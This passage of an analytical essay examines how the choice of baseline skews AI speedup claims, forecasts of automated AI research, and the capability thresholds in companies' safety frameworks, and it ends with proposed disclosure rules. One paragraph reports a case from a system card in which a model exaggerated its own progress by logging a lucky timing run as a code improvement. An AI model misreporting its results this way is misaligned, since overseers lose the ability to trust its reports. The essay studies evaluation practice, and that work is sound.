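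| Geometry | AlphaGeometry and Wu's method | Sinha and colleagues | 2.5 | 1.7 | 1.5 |
| Diagnosis | MAI-DxO, average and best doctor | Nori and colleagues | 4.0 | 2.0 | 2 |
| Programming | Developers' own estimate and the trial result | Becker and colleagues | 1.25 | 0.84 | 1.5 |

Most of the factors lie between 1.4 and 2.5, but those for fluid equations are far larger. In nine of the ten comparisons that McGreivy and Hakim reran, the stronger solver was at least about 100 times faster than the original baseline. A forecaster should therefore use corrections from the same field rather than an average of the whole column.

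Even within a field, the table is a biased sample. Auditors tend to pick results that are famous or look suspicious, and an audit that finds nothing wrong is harder to publish. McGreivy and Hakim's survey of 76 papers is more representative than their ten reruns. Since the papers with strong baselines tended to claim smaller gains, a correction taken from claims of spectacular gains is probably too large for modest ones. Some bias also runs in the other direction, because auditors can only correct a baseline when they know of a better one. Some claims that nobody has challenged may be just as weak.

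A forecaster can allow for this by estimating the probability p that the baseline is weak. If g is the typical correction for weak baselines in that field, the central estimate is

claimed gain / g^p

For a kernel with a claimed speedup of 3, a g of 1.9 and an even chance that the baseline is weak, this gives 2.2. That figure falls between the two possible speedups, 1.6 if the baseline is weak and 3 if it isn't, and a careful forecast would include both.

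### Why one flat discount fails

Halving every claimed gain would penalise people who chose a strong baseline, though it would be simpler. For example, GPT-5.5 achieved a speedup of 1.63 in the 16-bit test by Zhang and colleagues. Dividing that by the 1.9 from their 32-bit test would turn it into a 14% loss, even though the setting that produced the 1.9 makes no difference in the 16-bit format.

A flat discount also corrects some results twice. Qu and colleagues' main figure of 4.47 already uses the stronger baseline, so dividing it by 2.5 would leave 1.8. Agarwal and colleagues had already chosen the fastest baseline for each task, so dividing their median of 1.235 by the average Level 1 gap, which would reduce it to 1.01, would also correct it twice.

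The right discount can vary between tasks even when the methods are the same. *Optimizers for Diffusion Models* (2026) compared AdamW with newer optimizers on four tasks, using models that generate data by removing noise. After equal tuning, no newer optimizer beat AdamW on two of the tasks, and the improvements on a third were tiny. On the fourth, a language task, Muon and one other optimizer were substantially better than AdamW.

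The right discount can also vary with scale. *Tune the Baseline First* (2026) re-examined a method that changes how the Muon optimizer shrinks a model's parameters during training. Tuning the baseline left about 10% of the method's reported advantage on small models and 21% on models eight times larger. A forecaster who applied the small-model discount to the largest models would therefore understate the real gain by about half.

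Discounts also go out of date as benchmarks and models change. The factor of 1.9 comes from one PyTorch setting, and once a benchmark turns that setting on, its new results don't need the correction. Zhang and colleagues tested models in May 2026, so their results are weak evidence about later systems that search for hours.

### Baselines inside AI forecasts

Forecasts of when AI will automate AI research also depend on baselines. The AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, predicts when AI will reach a milestone it calls Automated Coder, the point at which a leading AI company would rather lose its human programmers than its AI ones. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) describes a version of the forecast that extrapolated METR's time horizon, so the predicted date depended directly on how long METR's contractors took to complete tasks. One of the forecasters noted that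 the longer tasks tended to have more skilled baseliners, but guessed that this made little practical difference.

The assumed shape of future growth affects the forecast far more than errors in the human times do. According to METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), changing the one parameter that controls whether horizon growth speeds up could move the milestone from 2028 to 2049, while a fivefold error in the human times would shift it by only about 16 months. METR (2026) also notes that its tasks are self-contained, while most human projects that last months require collaboration, so it is unclear what a horizon of several years would mean.

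In its second-quarter update for 2026, the AI Futures Project gave the most weight to coding uplift instead. The simple version of this method assumes that uplift minus 1 grows exponentially:

time to Automated Coder = d × log₂[(U − 1) / (u − 1)]

where u is the present uplift, U the uplift at the milestone and d the doubling time. One forecaster's median values were 2 for u, 20 for U and 5 months for d, which put the milestone 21 months away. But the evidence cited for u ranges from 1.04, in a METR trial that probably understated the effect, to 4, in Anthropic's staff survey. With the other values unchanged, these give 44 months and 13 months. Uncertainty about what programmers would have done without AI therefore moves the date by about two and a half years.

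The growth rate comes partly from Anthropic's surveys, in which reported uplift rose from 1.25 to 4 in seven months. The project argues that staff probably exaggerate, but that this wouldn't affect the doubling time much unless the exaggeration had grown. That holds if people overstate the extra output by a constant factor, but not if they overstate total output by one. If both answers were 1.2 times too high, the true uplifts would be 1.04 and 3.33, and uplift minus 1 would have grown 56-fold instead of 12-fold. If they were 1.5 times too high, the first survey would imply that AI slowed people down, and the formula would no longer work.

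The surveys also had different kinds of respondents, since the first figure comes from heavy users of Claude Code. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, a forecaster's essay on Claude Mythos Preview, adds that the later survey was an opt-in poll with fixed answer choices, and that the poll's example of a 1.25 uplift could have influenced the responses.

Epoch AI tried to estimate the no-AI baseline from finished work. It asked language models to estimate how long an experienced engineer without AI would have needed for each change made by 41 core contributors to OpenAI's Codex software. By these estimates, 8% of contributor-days in the second quarter of 2026 contained more than 24 hours of work, up from 2% a year earlier. Epoch AI treats the estimates as only an upper bound on the time saved, because without AI the engineers would have built less or built something different.

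METR's simpler model leaves out time horizons. It uses a version of Amdahl's law in which automated tasks take no time, so uplift = 1 / (1 − f), where f is the share of AI research that AI can do. The model assumes that f was between 25% and 50% in January 2026, which gives an uplift of 1.33 to 2. Dividing an uplift of 2 by 1.5 would lower f from 50% to 25%. At the model's assumed growth rates for early 2026, that would delay later milestones by roughly 8 to 22 months, depending on how readily better models automate more tasks.

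A forecaster then has to convert researcher uplift into overall progress, which also depends on computing power. Anthropic estimated that doubling its overall pace would take an uplift of roughly 40, about ten times the surveyed uplift of 4. Under the formula Kwa uses, 3.5 is enough. If both relationships are power laws, an uplift of 4 makes progress 1.3 times as fast by Anthropic's estimate and 2.1 times as fast by the formula. Dividing the surveyed uplift by 1.5 lowers these to 1.2 and 1.7, so the choice of conversion changes the result more than the discount does.

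Some forecasts also use a past trend as their baseline. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* reports that Anthropic's capability index was rising either 1.86 or 4.28 times as fast as before, depending on which earlier model marked the start of the new trend. The essay takes a middle value of about 3, which would cut the doubling time of METR's horizon from three months to one. Entering a one-month doubling time into the AI Futures Model gives full automation of AI research in January 2027, and a two-month doubling time gives July 2027. The author thinks the jump is probably an outlier.

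The AI Futures Project's third method extrapolates the leading AI company's revenue, so it needs no human comparator. All three methods gave similar dates for Automated Coder, which is mildly reassuring, but the forecasters concede they may have unconsciously chosen parameters that confirmed their existing views.

### The case for discounting less

A gain that disappears against a strong baseline may return with the next generation of models. If AI's gains on a task double at a steady rate, a weak baseline makes AI appear to reach a given level too early by

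doubling time × log₂(baseline gap)

On Anthropic's test of speeding up training code, the average speedup doubled about every 2.7 months. At that rate, AI would close a 1.9-fold gap in about two and a half months, and even the 150-fold gap between two fluid solvers in about 20 months.

Progress against strong baselines has also been fast, though it is harder to express as a doubling time. On GSO, which compares agents with expert patches, the best success rate rose more than eightfold in under a year. METR believes AI now speeds up experienced developers, whom early-2025 models slowed down. A forecaster who had ruled out such gains for good would have been wrong within about a year.

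This argument works only where the strong baseline leaves room for improvement. When Agarwal and colleagues profiled the training of a 14-billion-parameter language model, the optimizer step took 18% of the running time. That step has to move 88 gigabytes of data, which takes about 59 milliseconds at the speed the chip can achieve, and the existing code took 56. Future models might find a way to move less data, but they can't move the same data much faster by writing a better kernel.

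## How safety thresholds and reporting rules should treat baselines

AI companies also compare models with baselines to decide whether a model needs more protection under their safety rules. Most of these rules are voluntary frameworks in which a company lists capability thresholds and says what it will do when a model crosses one. A poorly chosen baseline can delay a harmless model or let a dangerous one through.

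### What the rules compare with

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has two tests for AI that automates AI research, and a model needs to meet only one. The substitution test uses Anthropic's own staff as the baseline. A model meets it if it could replace all the company's research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times their cost.

The acceleration test uses a past trend as its baseline. AI progress must reach double both the rate Anthropic would expect and the fastest rate it has seen over at least three generations of models, "in the absence of significant AI contributions to AI R&D". Automation must also be a plausible major cause of the acceleration.

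In Anthropic's example, computing grows threefold in a normal year and algorithms become three times as efficient, for a combined 9-fold scale-up. Doubling the rate means fitting two such years into one, so the threshold is a scale-up of 9 × 9 = 81. Because the baseline is squared, an error in it produces a larger error in the threshold. If a normal year were a 12-fold scale-up, the threshold would be 144.

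The February 2026 version of this test named 2018–2024 as the baseline period. Anthropic reworded it in April because readers could have taken it to mean doubling researchers' productivity, which is much easier than doubling the rate of progress.

Version 2 of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (April 2025) uses 2024 as its baseline for AI self-improvement. A model reaches the High level if it helps as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a strong mid-career engineer as an assistant, compared with how they worked in 2024. One way to reach the Critical level is to produce a model generation's worth of improvement in a fifth of the time it took in 2024 and sustain that pace for several months.

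Google DeepMind's framework has also used a past trend as a baseline. Its February 2025 version gave twice the 2020–2024 rate of progress as an example of substantial acceleration, while the September 2025 version referred only to historical rates, which is harder to check. According to the commentary *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, the current version, *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), merges the research and misalignment categories and still relies on internal judgement with limited external accountability.

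The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI models, published in July 2025, lets companies define their own risk levels. It also uses other models as a baseline by letting a company do less testing if its model is at least as safe as a "safe reference model".

For biological weapons, OpenAI's framework compares AI with the tools available in 2021, and Anthropic's policy gives the best AI models of 2023 as an example baseline.

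A strong baseline is the cautious choice when someone claims that AI is useful, but it makes a safety threshold harder to trigger. Suppose that without AI, progress would have slowed to 60% of its old rate as easy ideas ran out, and that AI raises it to 130%. AI has more than doubled the pace (1.3 / 0.6 = 2.2), but progress is only 30% faster than before, so it would not trigger Anthropic's acceleration test. Part of this example may already apply, since Anthropic describes internal use of recent models as "a key factor in maintaining the current rate of progress" in the system card for Claude Mythos 5.1.

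### Marginal risk

Marginal risk is the risk a model adds beyond what other available tools already allow. Suppose a given type of attacker would succeed 1% of the time with 2023 tools, 3% with the models already on the market, and 3.2% if a new model were also available. The increase from the 2023 baseline is 2.2 percentage points, but withholding the new model would prevent only 0.2 points of that increase. The main argument against a fixed old baseline is that it attributes existing risk to the new model.

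But if three companies sell equally capable models, each can truthfully say that withdrawing its own model would change little, even though withdrawing all three would remove a large risk.

Anthropic's earlier policy committed it to keeping its own models' risk acceptable whatever its competitors did. The current policy drops that commitment, on the grounds that if careful developers paused alone, those with the weakest protections would set the pace of AI development. Anthropic still promises to report each model's absolute risk. The risk report normally needs approval only from the chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy. If marginal risk plays a major role in a decision to go ahead, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must also approve the report.

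OpenAI's framework also allows weaker safeguards if a competitor releases a high-risk system without comparable protection, though OpenAI must announce the change publicly. Both rules make the marginal argument harder to use quietly, but the company that benefits from the argument still judges whether it is sound.

A safety report should give both the absolute risk, which shows how much protection society needs, and the marginal risk, which shows how much one company can reduce that risk by withholding a model.

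### Small steps that add up

If reviewers compare each model only with the one before, a large increase in risk can pass unnoticed. Suppose they investigate only when a model is at least 25% more dangerous than its predecessor, and each new model is 15% more dangerous than the last. They never investigate, yet after ten new models the danger has grown fourfold (1.15¹⁰ ≈ 4.0). If they had used the original model as a fixed baseline, they would have investigated the second new model.

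Recent Claude models show how small the gains between successive models can be. On Anthropic's capability index, which combines many benchmarks, Claude Mythos 5 scores 159.5, Claude Opus 5 scores 160.7 and Claude Mythos 5.1 scores 162.0. Each gain is about 1.3 points, but the 95% confidence intervals are 9 to 11 points wide, so neither comparison could establish that the newer model is more capable. Yet 25 gains of this size would add up to the full difference between Claude 3.5 Sonnet (released in June 2024, with a score of 130) and Claude Mythos 5.1.

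Anthropic's policy requires it to publish a new risk analysis when it releases a model that is "significantly more capable" than every model whose risks it has already publicly analysed. System cards, the safety documents that accompany new models, count as public analysis, so the baseline rises with each card. The company limits this drift by publishing a full risk report on all its released models every three to six months.

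The EU code limits drift by restricting which models can serve as the reference. A reference model must have been on the market before the code appeared or have gone through the full risk assessment. Companies may disregard minor increases in capability, but if they measure each new model against the same fully assessed one, the total increase eventually becomes too large to disregard. That protection would disappear if a model could become the next reference after only the lighter review.

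Fixed baselines also have practical problems. They get harder to reproduce, as METR found when developers refused to work without AI, and almost any model beats a sufficiently old baseline. In April 2026, Anthropic's threshold for novel biological and chemical weapons covered models that could "significantly help" attackers. In the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic concedes that, read very literally, many models already met this threshold just by making people more productive.

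The company rewrote that threshold in May. It now depends on whether a well-funded team could use the model in place of one of the few world-leading specialists the team would otherwise have to recruit. The 2023 baseline remains, but the threshold now specifies how far above it a model must be.

### Decisions after the tests saturated

Anthropic used to rely on a set of research tasks to rule out dangerous capability, because a model that failed them lacked skills it would probably need to speed up AI research. By April 2026, Anthropic's recent models had passed nearly all of them. On a kernel-writing task, the company equated a 200-fold speedup with eight hours of expert work and a 300-fold speedup with forty. Mythos Preview reached 399. Claude Opus 4.6 had reached 190 with the standard setup and 427 with an experimental one, so weaker elicitation could have put it below both thresholds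 instead of above them.

Passing these tests did not show that a model was dangerous, because they measured well-defined tasks with clear scores. The 52-fold speedup of training code came from one of these tests. Anthropic therefore had to base its decision on other evidence, some of which suggested that the model might be at or near the threshold. For example, its capability index had recently been rising up to 4.3 times as fast as before.

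Anthropic still concluded that Mythos Preview did not cross the threshold, though with less confidence than for any earlier model. Its main reason was that staff had used the model extensively and it did not seem close to replacing them. The company also interviewed the people behind the recent gains, who said the AI models of the time had not helped much. The interviews are the company's most direct evidence that AI did not cause the faster trend, but the public can't check them because the details are confidential.

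Another reason was that "early claims of large AI-attributable wins have not held up". In the first weeks of internal use, staff credited Mythos Preview with several major research contributions of its own. Anthropic investigated and found that each contribution was real, but smaller than people had thought or of a different kind. Sometimes the model had reliably carried out an approach a person had specified. In other cases, the full timeline made it unclear who deserved the credit.

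These claims had a weak baseline, because they credited the model with work that people had already done. But Anthropic acknowledges some selection bias, since it focused on positive claims. Checking only claims of large contributions will mostly shrink those claims, and it will miss any contributions that staff overlooked. A fairer audit would also examine a random sample of projects for which nobody had credited the AI.

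The system card describes a case in which Mythos Preview exaggerated its own progress. While optimizing a program, the model ran about 160 extra experiments, mostly repeats of the same code. The program typically ran in about 7.58 microseconds, but the model recorded a lucky 7.473 as a new best, an apparent improvement of 1.4% with no change to the code.

The staff surveys are weaker evidence. Of 18 people asked, one thought Mythos Preview could already replace an entry-level researcher, and four gave it an even chance of doing so after three months of work on the surrounding software. Anthropic suspected that follow-up conversations would lower these numbers, as they had for the previous model, but didn't hold any.

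METR (2026) later criticised similar evidence in its review of Anthropic's February risk report, which covered Opus 4.6. METR agreed that the risk was very low, but only because of evidence that had appeared since the model's release. It would probably have disagreed based on the report alone. It considered the survey too small and the answer options too coarse, and it criticised Anthropic for counting one missing answer as a no. METR also said the report overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research before it could fully automate it.

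The survey in which staff reported a fourfold uplift defined its baseline less clearly. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* gives one straightforward reading, which is that Anthropic would do equally well if its technical staff had no AI but did four hours' work in every hour. Any staff who were thinking only of the tasks they give to Claude were making a much weaker claim.

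For Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic did not run the saturated tests. It relied on daily use, the capability index and internal measures of research speed, many of which it has not published. It also used CoBench, in which a model gets a snapshot of Anthropic's code, logs and messages from a past date and must find the cause of a problem that engineers later solved. Anthropic thinks a model that could fully replace its researchers would score at least 85%, and Mythos 5.1 scored less. The engineers' findings are a good fixed baseline, but diagnosing faults is only part of research.

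Progress on the index also no longer appeared to be speeding up. Mythos 5.1 was above the trend from before Mythos Preview, but by about the same margin as other recent models. Anthropic concludes that Mythos Preview was a one-time jump, after which progress continued at its old rate, which would mean the doubling was not sustained.

That conclusion depends on still comparing new models with the old trend line. In June 2026, Anthropic described Claude Mythos 5 as "on the expected trendline of improvement". A reader needs to know whether that line was fitted before or after the jump, because a model can be exactly on a steeper line fitted afterward even when the pace of progress has doubled.

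METR also tested Mythos 5.1 before its release. In the statement Anthropic published, METR judged that the model probably could not fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks. It also suspected that the fourfold uplift was an overestimate.

### Discounting when the costs are unequal

A forecaster wants an estimate that is equally likely to be too high or too low. A safety decision also has to consider what each mistake would cost. Overrating a dangerous capability may mean an unnecessary delay, while underrating one could contribute to a catastrophe. Let p be the probability that a model has crossed the threshold, M the cost of missing that, and D the cost of a false alarm. Precautions are worthwhile if

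p × M > (1 − p) × D, which means p > D / (M + D)

If a miss costs 20 times as much as a false alarm, a probability of about 5% is enough.

The staff survey shows how this can change a decision. The discounted uplift of 2.7 is below the 3.5 needed to double the pace of AI progress under the formula Kwa uses, so a forecaster would say the pace probably hasn't doubled. But if the estimate is typically wrong by a factor of 1.6 in either direction, there is about a 28% chance that the true uplift is above 3.5. Precautions would then be worthwhile if missing a real doubling would do more than about 2.5 times as much harm as a false alarm.

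If doubling the pace of progress takes an uplift of roughly 40, as Anthropic estimates, the true uplift is almost certainly too low. No realistic difference between the harm of missing a doubling and the burden of unneeded precautions would then justify precautions on this evidence. The disagreement is therefore mostly about how much progress a given uplift produces, and being more cautious would not resolve it.

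Companies already apply unequal standards of proof in some areas, acting on a possible risk before it is proven. Anthropic says it is hard to be confident whether Mythos Preview could significantly help people with basic training make known biological or chemical weapons, but it applies the stronger protections anyway. OpenAI also acted on uncertainty in 2026, when it announced that it "cannot rule out critical cyber capabilities".

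False alarms do harm beyond causing delay. Blocking a model that finds security flaws also keeps it from the people who would fix them. Repeated warnings that prove unfounded make staff and officials slower to respond to the next one, and they give companies an excuse to raise the threshold. The old research tasks became uninformative in a similar way once every new model passed them.

Evaluators should correct a weak baseline in the same way for a safety report as for a forecast, state the remaining uncertainty, and leave the company to decide how cautious to be. The company can then take a minor precaution, such as extra monitoring, even when the probability of danger is low, and require stronger evidence before a major one, such as a long pause. If evaluators instead leave a gain inflated to be on the safe side, nobody can tell how cautious the final decision was.

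### What to disclose about a baseline

*STREAM (ChemBio)* is a reporting standard for tests of dangerous chemical and biological capabilities, written by researchers from several institutions in consultation with 23 experts. It covers how clearly developers report a test, not how good the test is. A developer who uses a human baseline should:

- describe the people and how the testers recruited them,
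- give their results and any differences between their test and the AI's,
- explain how the testers got good performance from them.

A developer that has no human baseline should explain why one would be unsuitable or impractical, then give and explain another point of comparison. Under other items, developers state which results would indicate or rule out a dangerous capability. They also state what conditions would prove their conclusions wrong and whether they registered those conditions before the test.

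The Mythos 5.1 system card follows much of this in a test of designing RNA sequences. Anthropic compares the model with 57 people from the top of the US job market in machine learning for biology. The participants had two to three hours, and the model had two hours of tool use. In another version, the model had 24 hours and could read earlier attempts. Anthropic warns that those results are not comparable with the human ones.

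In a related test, Claude predicts which modified viral shells, of a kind used in gene therapy, will assemble correctly. The test has no human baseline, so Anthropic compares Claude with a simple application of an existing protein model. This baseline works as an early warning because a capable model will beat it long before beating a specialist, but beating it would be poor evidence that Claude is better than biologists.

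Developers should also report changes to a test. When Anthropic updated the program that runs a set of virology questions, Opus 5's score fell from 0.59 to 0.55 and Mythos 5's rose from 0.56 to 0.59, which reversed their order. Anthropic considers the differences too small to matter, but a reader who compared one model's old score with the other's new score could mistake a change in the test for a change in capability.

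STREAM deals with one group of tests, but safety reports also rely on speedups, surveys and trends. A short disclosure list for all of these could be:

1. The exact baseline, including its version, settings and date, and why the testers chose it.
2. The best alternative available at the time, and the model's result against it.
3. The people in any human baseline, including their skill, time, pay and tools, how the testers counted failures, and whether the result is an average or the best attempt.
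4. The working time, computing, number of attempts and feedback that each side had.
5. The result against the previous model, and against a fixed baseline that stays the same in every report.
6. For any claim about acceleration, the earlier period used, the result with other starting points, and an estimate of progress without AI.
7. The result that would have changed the decision, written down before the test.

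Some of these details could help an attacker or reveal trade secrets. When details would be dangerous to publish, *STREAM (ChemBio)* recommends giving them to an independent body, such as a government AI safety institute, and including that body's statement in the public report.
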